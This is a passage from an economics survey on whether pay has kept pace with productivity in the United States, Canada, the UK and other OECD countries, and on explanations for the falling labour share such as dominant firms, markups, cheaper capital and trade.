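The estimates for Italy and reunified Germany are not significantly different from zero. The British estimate is significantly above 1, but it is based on just 20 observations around the financial crisis, when productivity and real pay slumped together. That slump probably contributed more to the high estimate than any unusual willingness among British employers to raise pay as productivity grew.

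### The re-estimate with data to 2019

Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, reran the American regressions with three more years of data and a broader index of consumer prices. They also looked separately at the period from 1997.

| Pay measure | 1973–2019 | 1997–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Median | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Production and nonsupervisory | 0.49 | 0.05 |

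The longer period confirms the earlier results. From 1997 on, the coefficients for both measures of typical pay are no longer significantly different from zero. There are only 20 observations, which again overlap, but separate tests also indicate that the relationship changed around then for typical pay and not for average pay.

Greenspon and colleagues suggest that measurement error may be part of the explanation. Both series for typical pay add benefits at the average rate for all workers, and any resulting error has probably grown along with benefits. But random errors in pay would make the coefficient less precise without shrinking it, so this explanation works only if the errors are related to productivity growth.

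In the early 2000s productivity grew faster than pay. After the Great Recession productivity growth collapsed, but pay growth fell much less. Both episodes lower the estimated coefficient on productivity growth, although the second was not especially bad for workers. A weak link between productivity and pay holds pay back when productivity grows quickly, but it also protects pay when productivity growth slows.

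In the Economic Policy Institute's index, productivity grew about 1.3% a year between late 2013 and late 2019, and 2.2% a year between the third quarters of 2022 and 2026. Typical pay grew 1.2% a year in both periods. Productivity growth was nearly a percentage point faster in the later period but pay growth was no faster, which is consistent with a coefficient near zero. Two periods are a weak test, particularly because the later one includes an oil shock, but they show no sign that the link has recovered.

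The Canadian results are weaker than the American ones. For average pay, Greenspon and colleagues find a coefficient of 0.47 for 1961–2019 and a statistically insignificant 0.28 for 1997–2019. Their coefficient for median pay from 1997 is −0.51. Taken literally, this would mean that faster productivity growth lowered Canadian median pay. They distrust this estimate because their measure of annual hours ignores changes in the number of weeks people work.

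They suspect that the link is weaker in Canada because its economy is small and open, so world markets determine much of what Canadian workers earn. Trade was 60% to 67% of Canadian GDP in the 2010s, compared with 26% to 30% in the United States. To test this explanation, they ran the regression for eight US regions, which are also small and open economies, and got coefficients of around 0.5, well below the national figure.

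The comparison only partly supports their explanation, because Americans can move from Ohio to Texas far more easily than Canadians can move abroad. Such moves even out pay between regions regardless of how local productivity changes.

The estimates for Canada also differ widely between the two studies. Using consumer prices and a similar period, the earlier study put the coefficient at 0.95, while the closest equivalent in the later study, for 1976–2019, is 0.39. The later study uses different data and subtracts depreciation from output. If such choices can more than halve the estimate for one country, the ranking of countries in the table above deserves little weight.

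### Unemployment and the late 1990s

On the day Stansbury and Summers released their paper, economists at the Economic Policy Institute objected in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* that the regression controlled for the change in unemployment but not for its level. When they added the level, the coefficient for production and nonsupervisory workers since 1975 fell from 0.6 to 0.5.

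They seem to have been answering an earlier draft. The December 2017 version includes both current and lagged unemployment, which together capture the level and the change:

$$\gamma u_t + \delta u_{t-1} = (\gamma + \delta)\,u_t - \delta\,(u_t - u_{t-1}).$$

Its coefficient for these workers is 0.53, close to the Institute's own figure, so this objection no longer makes much difference to the estimate.

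The Institute's economists also found that before 1973 the regression's constant term implied that production workers' pay would grow 2.5% a year even with no productivity growth. After 1975 the constant was about zero. Unemployment also averaged 1.8 percentage points higher in the later period, which held pay down further. These findings are consistent with Stansbury and Summers's conclusion that forces unrelated to productivity suppressed typical pay while productivity growth was pushing it up. The Institute attributes those forces to policy, but the regression cannot test that claim.

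Its most damaging finding is that, without the late 1990s, the coefficient for production and nonsupervisory workers falls to 0.3 and is no longer significant. The evidence for these workers therefore depends heavily on one boom, in which unemployment was also unusually low. The lower figure does not prove that the link is absent, because productivity growth changed most in those years and leaving them out removes much of the information in the data.

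Later figures from the Institute help to separate the two influences. The Economic Policy Institute's *Median wages kept pace with productivity during high-pressure labor markets* compares 1996–2002 and 2014–2024 with all other years since 1979:

| Growth per year | 1996–2002 and 2014–2024 | Other years since 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Median wage | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 10th-percentile wage | 2.7% | −0.6% |

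Productivity grew half a point faster in the good years, and the median wage grew 1.7 points faster. Even if wages rose one-for-one with productivity, faster productivity growth could account for less than a third of the improvement in the median wage. With the coefficient of 0.60 that Stansbury and Summers estimate for median wages, it accounts for less than a fifth. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of tight labour markets, because those years differed in ways other than low unemployment. But the gain at the 10th percentile was twice as large as at the median, as one would expect if employers were competing for scarce workers.

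Business cycles can bias the coefficient in either direction. Pay lags behind productivity in a recovery, which makes the link look too weak. When low-paid jobs disappear in a recession, average pay and productivity rise together, and the link looks too strong. Using three-year averages and controlling for unemployment reduces these biases but probably does not remove them.

### Does higher pay raise productivity?

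The regression would give a positive coefficient even if higher pay raised productivity, rather than the reverse. When labour becomes expensive, firms have more reason to buy machines or reorganise work, which raises output per hour. In that case, a policy that raised productivity by other means might raise pay by less than the coefficient suggests.

Some economists start from this direction of causation. Barrales-Ruiz, Kim and Mendieta-Muñoz, in *Time-varying endogenous productivity growth dynamics*, treat American productivity growth as a result of real wages, the cost of labour relative to capital, investment and the size of the economy. Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is wage-led in the long run*, estimate how GDP growth, the labour share and unemployment have influenced one another, and conclude that a higher labour share goes with faster growth in the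 long run.

Productivity and pay could quite plausibly each affect the other, and annual national data are poorly suited to separating the two effects. The regression lacks a change in productivity that clearly arose independently of pay. Stansbury and Summers call the ups and downs of productivity growth a "natural quasi-experiment", but that description is generous because those changes were not randomly assigned.

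### Testing whether technology caused the gap

If technological progress opened the gap between pay and productivity, Stansbury and Summers reason, then the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster. They compare four periods:

| Change per year | 1950–1973 | 1973–1996 | 1996–2003 | 2003–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.6% | +1.2% | +2.3% | +1.2% |
| Labour share | +0.1% | −0.3% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
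| Ratio of average to median pay | no data | +0.7% | +0.4% | +0.9% |

Contrary to the prediction, the labour share rose during the boom of 1996–2003, and inequality between average and median pay grew more slowly than before or after. The inequality result depends on the dates, though. In Bivens and Mishel's decomposition, which ends the boom in 2000, inequality widened the gap between productivity and median pay faster between 1995 and 2000 than in any other period.

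Regressions on three-year averages give similar results. The ratio of average to median pay had no relationship with productivity growth (coefficient 0.00). The labour share had none before 2000 either, but from 2000 each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with the labour share falling 0.43% a year faster. Productivity grew 1.3% a year between 2001 and 2014, so this would be enough to explain the labour share's whole decline of about 0.5% a year.

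That estimate is fragile. It comes from 14 observations, and with five-year averages it shrinks to 0.07, which is statistically insignificant and would explain about a fifth of the decline. Pay also takes time to respond, so an unexpected jump in productivity temporarily lowers the labour share, whatever its cause.

These tests are less independent of the pay regressions than they look, because growth in the ratio of average to median pay equals growth in average pay minus growth in median pay. The ratio's coefficient must therefore equal the coefficient for average pay minus the coefficient for median pay, apart from small differences in the data. For 1975–2015 that is 0.74 minus 0.73, or almost zero, as Stansbury and Summers report.

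The same subtraction gives a different answer with other figures. The difference is 0.21 when production and nonsupervisory pay replaces median pay. In Greenspon and colleagues' estimates for 1997–2019, it is 0.26 for median pay and 0.54 for production and nonsupervisory pay. In recent decades, then, pay inequality does seem to have widened more when productivity grew faster, as a technological explanation predicts. The samples are small, but no smaller than those behind the doubts about the post-2000 labour share.

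Even a precise estimate of zero would not rule out every technological explanation. Automation can replace many workers while making production only slightly cheaper, so it can lower the labour share a lot while raising productivity very little. Suppose automation adds a steady 0.2 points to annual productivity growth and reduces the labour share by 0.4% a year, while all other sources of productivity growth vary between 0 and 2 points and don't affect the share. Productivity growth then ranges from 0.2% to 2.2% while the labour share falls at a constant rate, so the test would show no relationship between them even though automation caused the entire fall.

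The constant term in the regression absorbs any such steady influence, which matters for pay inequality too. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that technology raised the demand for skill at a roughly constant pace, and that inequality grew because educational attainment rose more slowly. Technology is essential to their account, but the account does not imply that inequality follows the ups and downs of productivity.

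The test is more useful against theories in which faster progress of the ordinary kind directly widens the gap. It also counts against the view that cheaper machinery lowered the labour share by leading firms to replace workers with it. If that view were right, the share should have fallen fastest when the relative price of investment goods fell fastest. Stansbury and Summers find no such relationship over the postwar period, and the opposite relationship since 2000.

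DeLong (2018), in *Should-Read*, accepted that past productivity growth had little to do with rising inequality, but preferred to answer "not yet" rather than "no" because newer technologies might have a different effect.

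## The record in other OECD countries

The OECD's data show that its members, mostly high-income countries, differ widely in how far pay fell behind productivity and in why. If new technology alone had caused the gap, it should have been much the same in every rich country, because they can all buy the same machines and software.

### The average across 24 countries

Schwellnus, Kappeler and Pionnier (2017), in *Decoupling of Wages from Productivity*, compared median pay with productivity in 24 OECD countries, in most cases from 1995 to 2012 or 2013. Median pay grew 0.9% a year on average, more slowly than productivity. The average gives every country the same weight, unlike the ILO's population-weighted index.

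National accounts don't report median compensation, so Schwellnus and colleagues estimate it by multiplying average compensation by the ratio of median to average wages among full-time workers. They measure pay and productivity per worker rather than per hour, and adjust both for inflation using output prices. Median pay can therefore lag productivity only if the labour share or the ratio of median to average wages falls.

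Both fell. The ratio dropped by about 2 percentage points on average, and the labour share by 2.5 points in a slightly larger group of 31 countries. The fall in the labour share shrinks when certain industries are left out:

| Change in labour share, 1995–2014, in percentage points | 31 countries | G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Without housing | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Without housing, farming and mining | −0.6 | −0.1 |
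| Without housing, farming, mining and public services | −1.1 | −0.2 |

Suppose the labour share started at two thirds and the median wage at 85% of the average. Median pay would then have ended up about 6% behind productivity in the whole economy, and about 4% behind with all these industries excluded.

Norway shows why the exclusions matter. Its labour share fell 3.8 points across the whole economy but rose 0.7 points without the excluded industries, because rising oil prices had raised mining profits. Part of those profits went into a national wealth fund rather than to private owners. Including public services distorts the average in the other direction. Their measured output is mostly staff pay, so their labour share hardly moves, which makes changes in other industries look smaller in the average.

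All of the average fall in the labour share came before 2005, and some of it reversed afterwards, probably in part because of the financial crisis. In the United States, by contrast, the share has since fallen to record lows.

Wage inequality rose more consistently. The ratio of median to average wages fell in all of the 24 countries except Italy and Spain. Pay at the 90th percentile grew about as fast as median pay, so the increase in inequality was mostly at the very top. In the nine countries with suitable tax records, wages of the top 1% grew several times as fast as the median wage. Low earners did no better than middle earners, according to the OECD's *Good Jobs for All in a Changing World of Work*.

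### Fast growth with a wide gap, slow growth with none

The labour share fell in 20 of the 31 countries and rose in 11. These are some of the contrasting cases, using the study's figures for annual growth in median compensation and for the total change in the labour share:

| Country | Median pay, output prices | Median pay, consumer prices | Labour share, whole economy (points) | Labour share, excluding the industries above (points) |
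|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 2.0% | 1.0% | −11.9 | −14.5 |
| Poland | 2.0% | 1.6% | −14.2 | −8.6 |
| Sweden | 2.0% | 2.3% | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Germany | 0.5% | −0.3% | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Japan | 0.3% | −0.6% | −6.1 | −5.5 |
| United States | 0.2% | 0.0% | −4.0 | −4.3 |
| Italy | −0.1% | −0.2% | +2.1 | +7.6 |

Productivity grew very fast in Korea and Poland, and median pay grew much more slowly. Between 1995 and 2024, output per hour rose from $14 to $52 in Korea (about 4.6% a year) and from $20 to $52 in Poland (about 3.4% a year), according to XYZ's *A Polish worker is as productive as a South Korean*. The comparison with pay is rough because the pay figures are per worker and stop around 2013.

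Excluding farming and mining removes nearly half of the fall in Poland's labour share. The study assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in their industry. Poland had many small farmers, so the decline of farming probably lowered the measured share without any employer becoming less generous. wiiw's *Decoupling of productivity from wages* links the different patterns in Central and Eastern Europe to whether countries specialised in manufacturing or lost it after joining the EU.

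Median pay grew as fast in Sweden as in Korea and Poland, but Sweden's labour share rose and its wage inequality increased by less than average. Swedish median pay grew slightly faster than productivity. When the housing, primary and public sectors are excluded, median pay appears to have grown at least as fast as productivity in about a third of the 24 countries, including Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden.

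Italy is on that list even though its median pay fell slightly. Its labour share rose and its median wage gained on the average wage, so median pay could fall only because output per worker fell too. Measured in output prices, median pay fell about 2% in Italy over 17 years and rose about 43% in Korea over 18. The median Korean worker received a shrinking share of output but still gained much more than the median Italian worker, because Korean output grew quickly.

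In Japan, the gap between productivity and median wages came almost entirely from a fall in the labour share, since the ratio of median to average wages hardly changed. In Germany, real median pay either rose or fell, depending on the price index used.

Schwellnus (2019), in slides also titled *Decoupling of Wages from Productivity*, extended the comparison to about 2016. The gap was widest in Ireland, the United States and Korea. Estonia, Italy and Spain were at the other end of the range.

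### Why another study ranks the countries differently

A comparison of 11 countries, over periods that start in the mid-1980s or later and end between 2010 and 2013, gives a rather different ranking. Uguccioni and Sharpe (2016), in *Decomposing the Productivity-Wage Nexus in Selected OECD Countries, 1986-2013*, measure median earnings without employers' social contributions and adjust them for consumer prices, so their gap includes benefits and price differences, which the OECD study leaves out. The last column below adds up only the parts they attribute to the labour share and to inequality, so it is closer to the OECD's measure.

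| Country | Productivity, growth per year | Median earnings, growth per year | Gap (points) | From labour share and inequality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.63% | 0.15% | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Germany | 1.39% | 0.05% | 1.34 | 0.82 |
| France | 1.71% | 0.88% | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| Denmark | 1.61% | 0.97% | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Canada | 1.18% | 0.57% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| United Kingdom | 1.65% | 1.26% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
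| Netherlands | 1.27% | 0.98% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Finland | 2.20% | 2.06% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Spain | 1.05% | 1.29% | −0.24 | 0.05 |
| Norway | 1.80% | 2.09% | −0.28 | 0.60 |
| Ireland | 3.75% | 4.11% | −0.36 | 1.45 |

France and Denmark have sizeable gaps in the fourth column and none in the last. Employers' social contributions account for most of the difference between the two columns. Whether French workers lost out depends on how much they value the benefits those contributions fund.

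Ireland has the smallest gap between productivity and pay when pay is measured by earnings in household surveys, but the largest when it is measured by compensation in the national accounts. The survey earnings grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than compensation. Compensation includes benefits, which would have had to collapse to explain the difference. More likely, the surveys and the accounts are inconsistent with each other, so the survey figures are not good evidence that Ireland passed its productivity growth on to workers.

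Productivity rose about 55% in both the United States and the United Kingdom between 1986 and 2013, but median earnings rose only 4% in the United States and 40% in Britain. About four fifths of the difference in how far earnings fell behind productivity comes from prices, because consumer prices rose faster than output prices in the United States and more slowly in Britain. Inequality added almost the same amount to the gap in each country, 0.52 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.49 in Britain, so British workers' larger gain in purchasing power did not come from employers sharing income much more evenly.

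The German figures need care as well, because Uguccioni and Sharpe pool the annual earnings of full-time and part-time employees and divide by average hours for the whole economy. If part-time work spreads, median annual earnings can fall relative to the average even when nobody's hourly pay changes, and this method counts that fall as rising inequality.

Canada's gap was less than half the American one, even though regressions find a weaker link between productivity growth and pay growth there.

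### The United Kingdom since 1981

*Have Productivity and Pay Decoupled in the UK?* (Teichgräber and Van Reenen, 2022) is the most detailed study of a single country outside North America. Between 1981 and 2019, British output per hour and employees' average hourly compensation both rose 87%. The median hourly wage rose 62%, which left it about 13% lower than if it had kept pace with output per hour.

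| Source of the 24.7-point gap between productivity and the median wage | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pay grew faster at the top | 14.4 |
| Pensions and other non-wage compensation grew faster than wages | 8.4 |
| Differences between the wage survey and the national accounts | 3.4 |
| Consumer prices rose more slowly than output prices | −1.3 |
| Average compensation compared with productivity | −0.1 |

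Average compensation kept up only over the period as a whole:

| Growth per year | Productivity | Average compensation | Median wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1996 | 2.38% | 1.61% | 1.51% |
| 1996–2007 | 2.28% | 3.38% | 2.25% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.17% |

Average pay in Britain fell well behind productivity in the 15 years to 1996, opening a gap like the American one, but it made up all the lost ground by 2007. Since then the problem has been that output per hour has barely grown, and median wages have grown at almost the same rate.

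Workers also gained less from the recovery in average compensation than the figures suggest. In the early 2000s, many British firms paid large sums into their pension funds because the funds could not cover the pensions promised. The national accounts count these payments as compensation of current employees, though much of the money went to people who had already retired. Teichgräber and Van Reenen cite research finding that firms held down wages to help fund the payments. Excluding benefits, average wages grew 1.55% a year over the whole period, while productivity grew 1.67%.

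These figures also leave out the self-employed, who grew from 11.8% to 15.7% of the British workforce. Their income per person rose about 50%, compared with 80% for employees. More of the self-employed were working without staff, which pays less, and their hours fell sharply. When Teichgräber and Van Reenen include the self-employed and leave out non-wage compensation, the British labour share falls by 3.5 points between 1981 and 2019.

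That correction weakens the contrast with the United States but does not remove it. On any of these measures, most of the British gap is between high earners and everyone else.

### Real wages since the inflation of 2021–2023

After the pandemic, prices rose faster than wages in most OECD countries, and real wages have taken years to recover. The OECD's *Real wages continue to recover* (2025) reported that they were still below their early 2021 level in about two thirds of member countries. *The real wage recovery is slowing down, OECD warns* (2026), by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, put the number of countries below that level at 19 of 37 by March 2026. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2026), published in July, put it at 13 of 37 for the first quarter of the year.

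Real wages grew 2.2% on average over the year to that quarter, down from 2.7% a year earlier. These figures predate the 2026 rise in energy prices, which the OECD expects to slow the recovery further.

Italy has the largest shortfall among the big economies. Its real wages were 6.1% below their early 2021 level, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OECD inflation soars real wages fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026*, and the OECD forecasts that Italian prices will rise 3% in 2026 and wages only about 2.2%. Real wages in Australia, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand and Sweden were also more than 2% below their early 2021 level. Before 2013, median pay in Sweden and Denmark had kept up well with productivity, so their shortfalls suggest that a country can pass on productivity growth over decades and still fail to protect pay from a sudden price rise. Many workers in both countries have wages set by fixed-term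 collective agreements, which the OECD notes are slow to respond to a burst of inflation.

Productivity growth has also slowed. Output per hour grew about 1% a year on average across the OECD between 2019 and 2025, half the rate of 1995–2019. Even at that pace, it would rise about 5% in five years, so in a country with average productivity growth and real wages no higher than in early 2021, a new gap of roughly 5% has opened between productivity and wages.

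More expensive imported energy explains some of this, but profits also contributed unusually heavily to the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which suggests that labour's share fell too. That has since been reversing. In most OECD countries, labour costs per unit of output rose faster than profits per unit over the year to the first quarter of 2026, the opposite of the recent American pattern.

The lowest-paid workers have done better than middle earners. In the 30 OECD countries with a national minimum wage, the real minimum wage was on average 11% higher in April 2026 than five years before. It was lower than in January 2021 only in Canada and the United States. Minimum wages also rose slightly relative to median wages, from 54.9% of the median in 2021 to 55.6% in 2025.

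### How far the differences count against technology

Schwellnus and colleagues conclude from the differences between countries that technology and globalisation cannot fully account for the gap, and that national policies may matter a good deal. Figures from Uguccioni and Sharpe support this conclusion. Productivity grew between 1.4% and 1.7% a year in France, Denmark, Germany and the United States. Changes in the labour share and inequality together took 0.7 to 0.8 points a year off the median worker's pay growth in Germany and the United States but nothing in France and Denmark, a difference that is hard to explain if technology determines the outcome.

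This variation is much less of a problem for a theory in which technology widens the gap everywhere and other factors widen or narrow it in each country. If automation took 0.4 percentage points a year off median pay growth in every country, and wage bargaining, tax and trade together added or subtracted up to another 0.4, the gap would range from zero to 0.8 points. That is about the spread among those four countries, even though automation would account for all of the average gap.

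Countries with access to the same technology may also have used it to different extents. A country full of car factories has more use for industrial robots than one that depends on tourism. National averages can't show whether a country resisted the effects of a technology or hardly adopted it.

Wage inequality rose in nearly every country, which is the best evidence in these data for a shared cause. That cause could be technology or trade, or governments may have made similar policy changes at around the same time. The usual technology explanation, that computers raise demand for skilled workers in general, fits poorly with gains concentrated in the top 1%. Schwellnus and colleagues suggest a different one, in which digital products can be copied cheaply and sold worldwide, so a few leading firms earn enough to pay their key staff extremely high wages.

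## Industry and firm evidence: dominant firms, trade and cheaper capital

A country's labour share can fall even when every firm pays workers the same fraction of its income as before, if sales move towards firms where that fraction is low. Economists who favour this explanation call the growing firms superstars. Others argue that cheaper machinery has replaced workers, or that firms have moved labour-intensive work abroad. Each explanation has supporting evidence from firms, industries or countries, and each faces serious objections.

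### How the total can fall when no firm cuts its share

In this invented economy, the dominant firm triples its output while the ordinary firm stands still.

| | Value added, first year | Value added, later year | Labour share, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | $50 million | $50 million | 70% |
| Dominant firm | $50 million | $150 million | 40% |
| Both firms | $100 million | $200 million | 55%, then 47.5% |

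Suppose every worker earns $25 an hour in both years. Output doubles but hours rise only 73%, so output per hour rises 16%. Average pay has therefore fallen behind productivity, even though neither firm has become less generous.

The dominant firm's labour share is low because of its markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit. With a Cobb-Douglas production function and competitive wages, a firm's labour share is

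$$\text{labour share} = \frac{1-a}{m},$$

where $m$ is the markup and $1-a$ is the exponent on labour. If $1-a$ is 0.7, a firm that sells at marginal cost pays 70% of its value added to workers, and a firm that charges 75% more than marginal cost pays 40%.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that tougher competition could cause such a shift in sales. If the internet makes prices easier to compare, customers leave inefficient firms for efficient ones, which can undercut their rivals and still earn a wide margin. But competition also makes each firm cut its markup, which raises its labour share. In their model, the overall labour share falls only if productivity is distributed very unevenly between firms. Under the Pareto distribution, which economists often assume, the two effects cancel exactly.

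Theory therefore doesn't settle the direction. The shift in sales could also come from software that is profitable only at a large scale, or from weak enforcement of competition law.

### Evidence from American firms

Autor and colleagues used data for 1982 to 2012 from the Economic Census, which the government takes every five years. The six sectors they studied cover about 80% of employment. Sales became more concentrated on average. The share of an industry's sales going to its 20 largest firms rose by about 2.7 percentage points every five years in retail and about 0.9 points in manufacturing.

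Labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, an additional 10-percentage-point rise in the top 20 firms' share of sales was associated with an additional 2.3-point fall in payroll as a share of value added. The other five sectors show the same pattern for payroll as a share of sales. In manufacturing, the pattern disappears when concentration is measured by employment instead of sales, which is consistent with firms growing large without hiring many people.

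They then split the fall in manufacturing's labour share, including benefits, into four parts:

| Source of the change, 1982–2012 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average labour share of surviving firms, each counted equally | −0.2 |
| Shift towards low-share firms among survivors | −18.7 |
| Firms that closed | −5.5 |
| New firms | +5.9 |
| Total | −18.5 |

The second row accounts for almost the whole fall, but it includes firms whose own labour share fell as they grew, as well as growing firms whose share was already low. Suppose the two invented firms both start at 55%, and then one triples its output and drops to 40% while the other rises to 70%. The total again falls from 55% to 47.5%, and the simple average again stays at 55%. This method would attribute the entire fall to output shifting towards low-share firms, even though the growing firm's own labour share fell by 15 points. Falls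 within large firms explained more of the decline when Autor and colleagues tried other methods.

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, used census records for individual factories to distinguish between these possibilities. Manufacturing's labour share fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the median factory's rose by more than 3 percentage points. By 2012, factories with labour shares below 32% produced half of manufacturing's value added, though employment had shifted towards them far less than value added had.

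They tested whether the fall came from factories that were already large cutting their labour shares. If each factory's weight had stayed at its 1982 level, the total labour share would have fallen by only 4 points instead of 22. This test covers only factories that operated throughout 1967–2012, which produced about a twelfth of manufacturing's value added. The fall came from factories whose labour share dropped as they grew, as in the second version of the example, and not from factories with permanently low labour shares coming to dominate production.

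These spells are usually short. Nearly 60% of the factories in the bottom fifth of their industry by labour share have left that group five years later. Kehrig and Vincent call these factories "shooting stars". They have high value added per worker, and their wages are not unusually low, which counts against employer power over wages as the main cause in manufacturing. They also charge more than their competitors, and their prices rise as their value added does. A factory that grew because it became more efficient would be more likely to cut its prices, so Kehrig and Vincent point to demand, such as a popular new product or a strong brand.

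The largest companies, by contrast, have become more likely to stay at the top. Of the 500 largest listed American firms by sales in 2015, 82% had been on the list five years earlier, compared with 66% of those on the 2000 list. Both findings can be right, because a company can stay very large without keeping an unusually low labour share.

Autor and colleagues estimate that rising concentration explains about half of the fall in payroll relative to sales outside finance (0.97 of 1.86 percentage points), though they call their estimates of its size "highly speculative". In manufacturing alone, it explains only a tenth. About two thirds of the fall in manufacturing's payroll share came before 1997, and concentration there had hardly risen by then. Manufacturing's shift towards producers with low labour shares is well documented, but for most of the period it did not result from a few firms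 taking over their industries.

Measured concentration also depends on how researchers define a market. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) reviews studies that group products by what consumers see as substitutes and find that concentration has fallen since 1994. Other studies find that concentration has risen nationally but fallen in many local markets, as chains expand into towns that one local shop used to dominate. These findings weaken the claim that big firms face less competition. They matter less for the labour share, which falls when sales move to firms with low labour shares, whether or not those firms have local rivals.

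### The dispute over markups and profits

If firms have gained the power to charge more, markups should have risen. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimate that American firms' average markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. The median firm's markup did not change. Markups grew at firms that already had high ones, and those firms also gained market share. De Loecker and colleagues also find that the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%.

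Nobody observes marginal cost directly, so they infer the markup from

$$m = \frac{\text{percentage rise in output from 1\% more of an input}}{\text{spending on that input as a share of sales}}.$$

The input is "cost of goods sold", an item in company accounts that covers materials and some labour. If a 1% increase in this input raises output by 0.85%, and the input equals 70% of revenue, the markup is 0.85 / 0.70, or about 1.21. If the input's share of revenue falls to 53%, the markup rises to about 1.60.

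The method estimates the numerator of this fraction and assumes it is the same for firms with different technologies. If a large firm replaces workers with machines, its cost of goods sold falls and the formula gives a higher markup, even if its price has not changed relative to marginal cost. Grossman and Oberfield also cite research in which markups calculated from labour and from materials moved in opposite directions. Including marketing and management in costs makes the estimated rise in markups much smaller.

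The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the size of the fall in the labour share. If technology had not changed, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would have lowered the labour share from 62% to 47%. The official American share was about 56% at its low in 2013 and about 58% in 2020, according to Grossman and Oberfield. Either something else offset most of the effect or markups rose by much less.

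Recent work supports the second possibility. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment under the same title, report that the original result depends on unreported restrictions that removed 27% of the available observations. In the full sample, markups rise less until late in the period, and finance and insurance firms account for almost all of the increase. Without those firms the increase is modest, as Benkard and colleagues found in the 2025 version. De Loecker and Eeckhout, whose 2017 working paper estimated that markups rose from 18% to 67%, have replied, and their critics have responded.

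The comment seriously weakens the case for an economy-wide surge in markups, but it does not affect the markups that Autor and colleagues calculated from census data on manufacturing. Weighted by firm size, those markups rose 17% by one method and 50% by another, while the typical firm's markup changed little. The 17% rise would explain about two fifths of the fall in manufacturing's labour share, and the 50% rise would explain all of it. But some of these calculations use the labour share to work out the markup, so the explanation is partly circular.

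The economist Simcha Barkai estimated what investors would need to earn on firms' buildings, machines and software, using returns on corporate debt and equity plus depreciation. He counted whatever remained after wages and this cost of capital as pure profit. By this measure, capital's share of American value added fell by 22% between 1984 and 2014, and pure profit's share rose by 13.5 percentage points.

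Much of this result depends on interest rates. Unusually high rates in the early 1980s made capital look expensive and profit look small at the start of the period. Karabarbounis and Neiman point out that the same approach gives a higher profit share before that spike than today, which is hard to reconcile with a steady growth of monopoly. Profits would also look too large if the accounts leave out some of firms' capital, such as brands or know-how.

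### Cheaper capital

The best-known version of this explanation comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), who compared long-run trends across countries. They found that the labour share tended to fall more where the price of investment goods fell more relative to other prices. They estimate that a global fall of about 25% in this relative price explains about half of the decline in the global labour share.

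Cheaper machines don't automatically raise capital's share of income. Firms buy more machines but pay less for each, so the total bill can go either way. If the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is constant, wages are competitive and there are no pure profits, then

$$\text{new capital share} = \text{old capital share} \times \left(\frac{\text{new cost of capital}}{\text{old cost of capital}}\right)^{1-\sigma},$$

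with the cost of capital measured relative to output prices. The result for a 25% fall in that cost, starting from a labour share of 62%, depends entirely on $\sigma$:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40.8% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| 0.8 | 35.9% | 64.1% |

When the elasticity $\sigma$ is above 1, firms add more than enough machines to offset the lower price, and labour's share falls. When it is below 1, they add too few to offset it, and labour's share rises. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate it at 1.25. According to Grossman and Oberfield, most estimates are below 1, which implies that cheaper capital would have raised labour's share.

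The comparison between countries has weaknesses of its own. Many countries import most of their machinery, so opening up to trade makes capital cheaper but also changes the demand for labour in other ways. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short found that the correlation disappears when the data are chosen by different rules, or when the cost of capital includes changes in interest rates.

A narrower version is more plausible, in which equipment may replace less skilled workers and make skilled ones more useful. A single elasticity for all capital and all labour would hide this difference. Industries that relied more on equipment than on buildings had larger falls in their labour shares. Autor and colleagues also found larger falls in manufacturing industries that started with more capital relative to value added, but allowing for this hardly changed their result for concentration. Cheaper equipment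 and the growth of dominant firms therefore seem to be partly separate influences on the labour share, at least in comparisons between industries.

### Trade and offshoring

Offshoring can lower the labour share at home without changing anyone's pay. Suppose a manufacturer earns $40 million of value added from assembly and pays $32 million of it to workers. It earns another $60 million from design and marketing and pays workers $30 million of that. Its labour share is 62%. If it moves assembly abroad, only design and marketing remain, and its domestic labour share falls to 50%.

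Elsby and colleagues looked for this effect across American industries. They measured each industry's exposure to imports by how much its value added would have to grow if the country produced everything it bought. Between 1993 and 2010, the labour share tended to fall more in industries whose exposure grew more.

The finding doesn't show that imports were the cause. Industries may import more because their domestic costs have changed, and the measure does not distinguish labour-intensive imports from others. Autor and colleagues reproduced the result, but it vanished once they allowed for a general difference between manufacturing and other sectors. The correlation arose entirely because manufacturing had both more import competition and larger falls in its labour share.

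Within manufacturing, labour's share of income tended, if anything, to rise in industries that faced more imports from China. These industries lost sales, jobs and value added, but their payroll shrank by less than their value added. Trade badly hurt some workers, but it did not lower labour's share in their industries.

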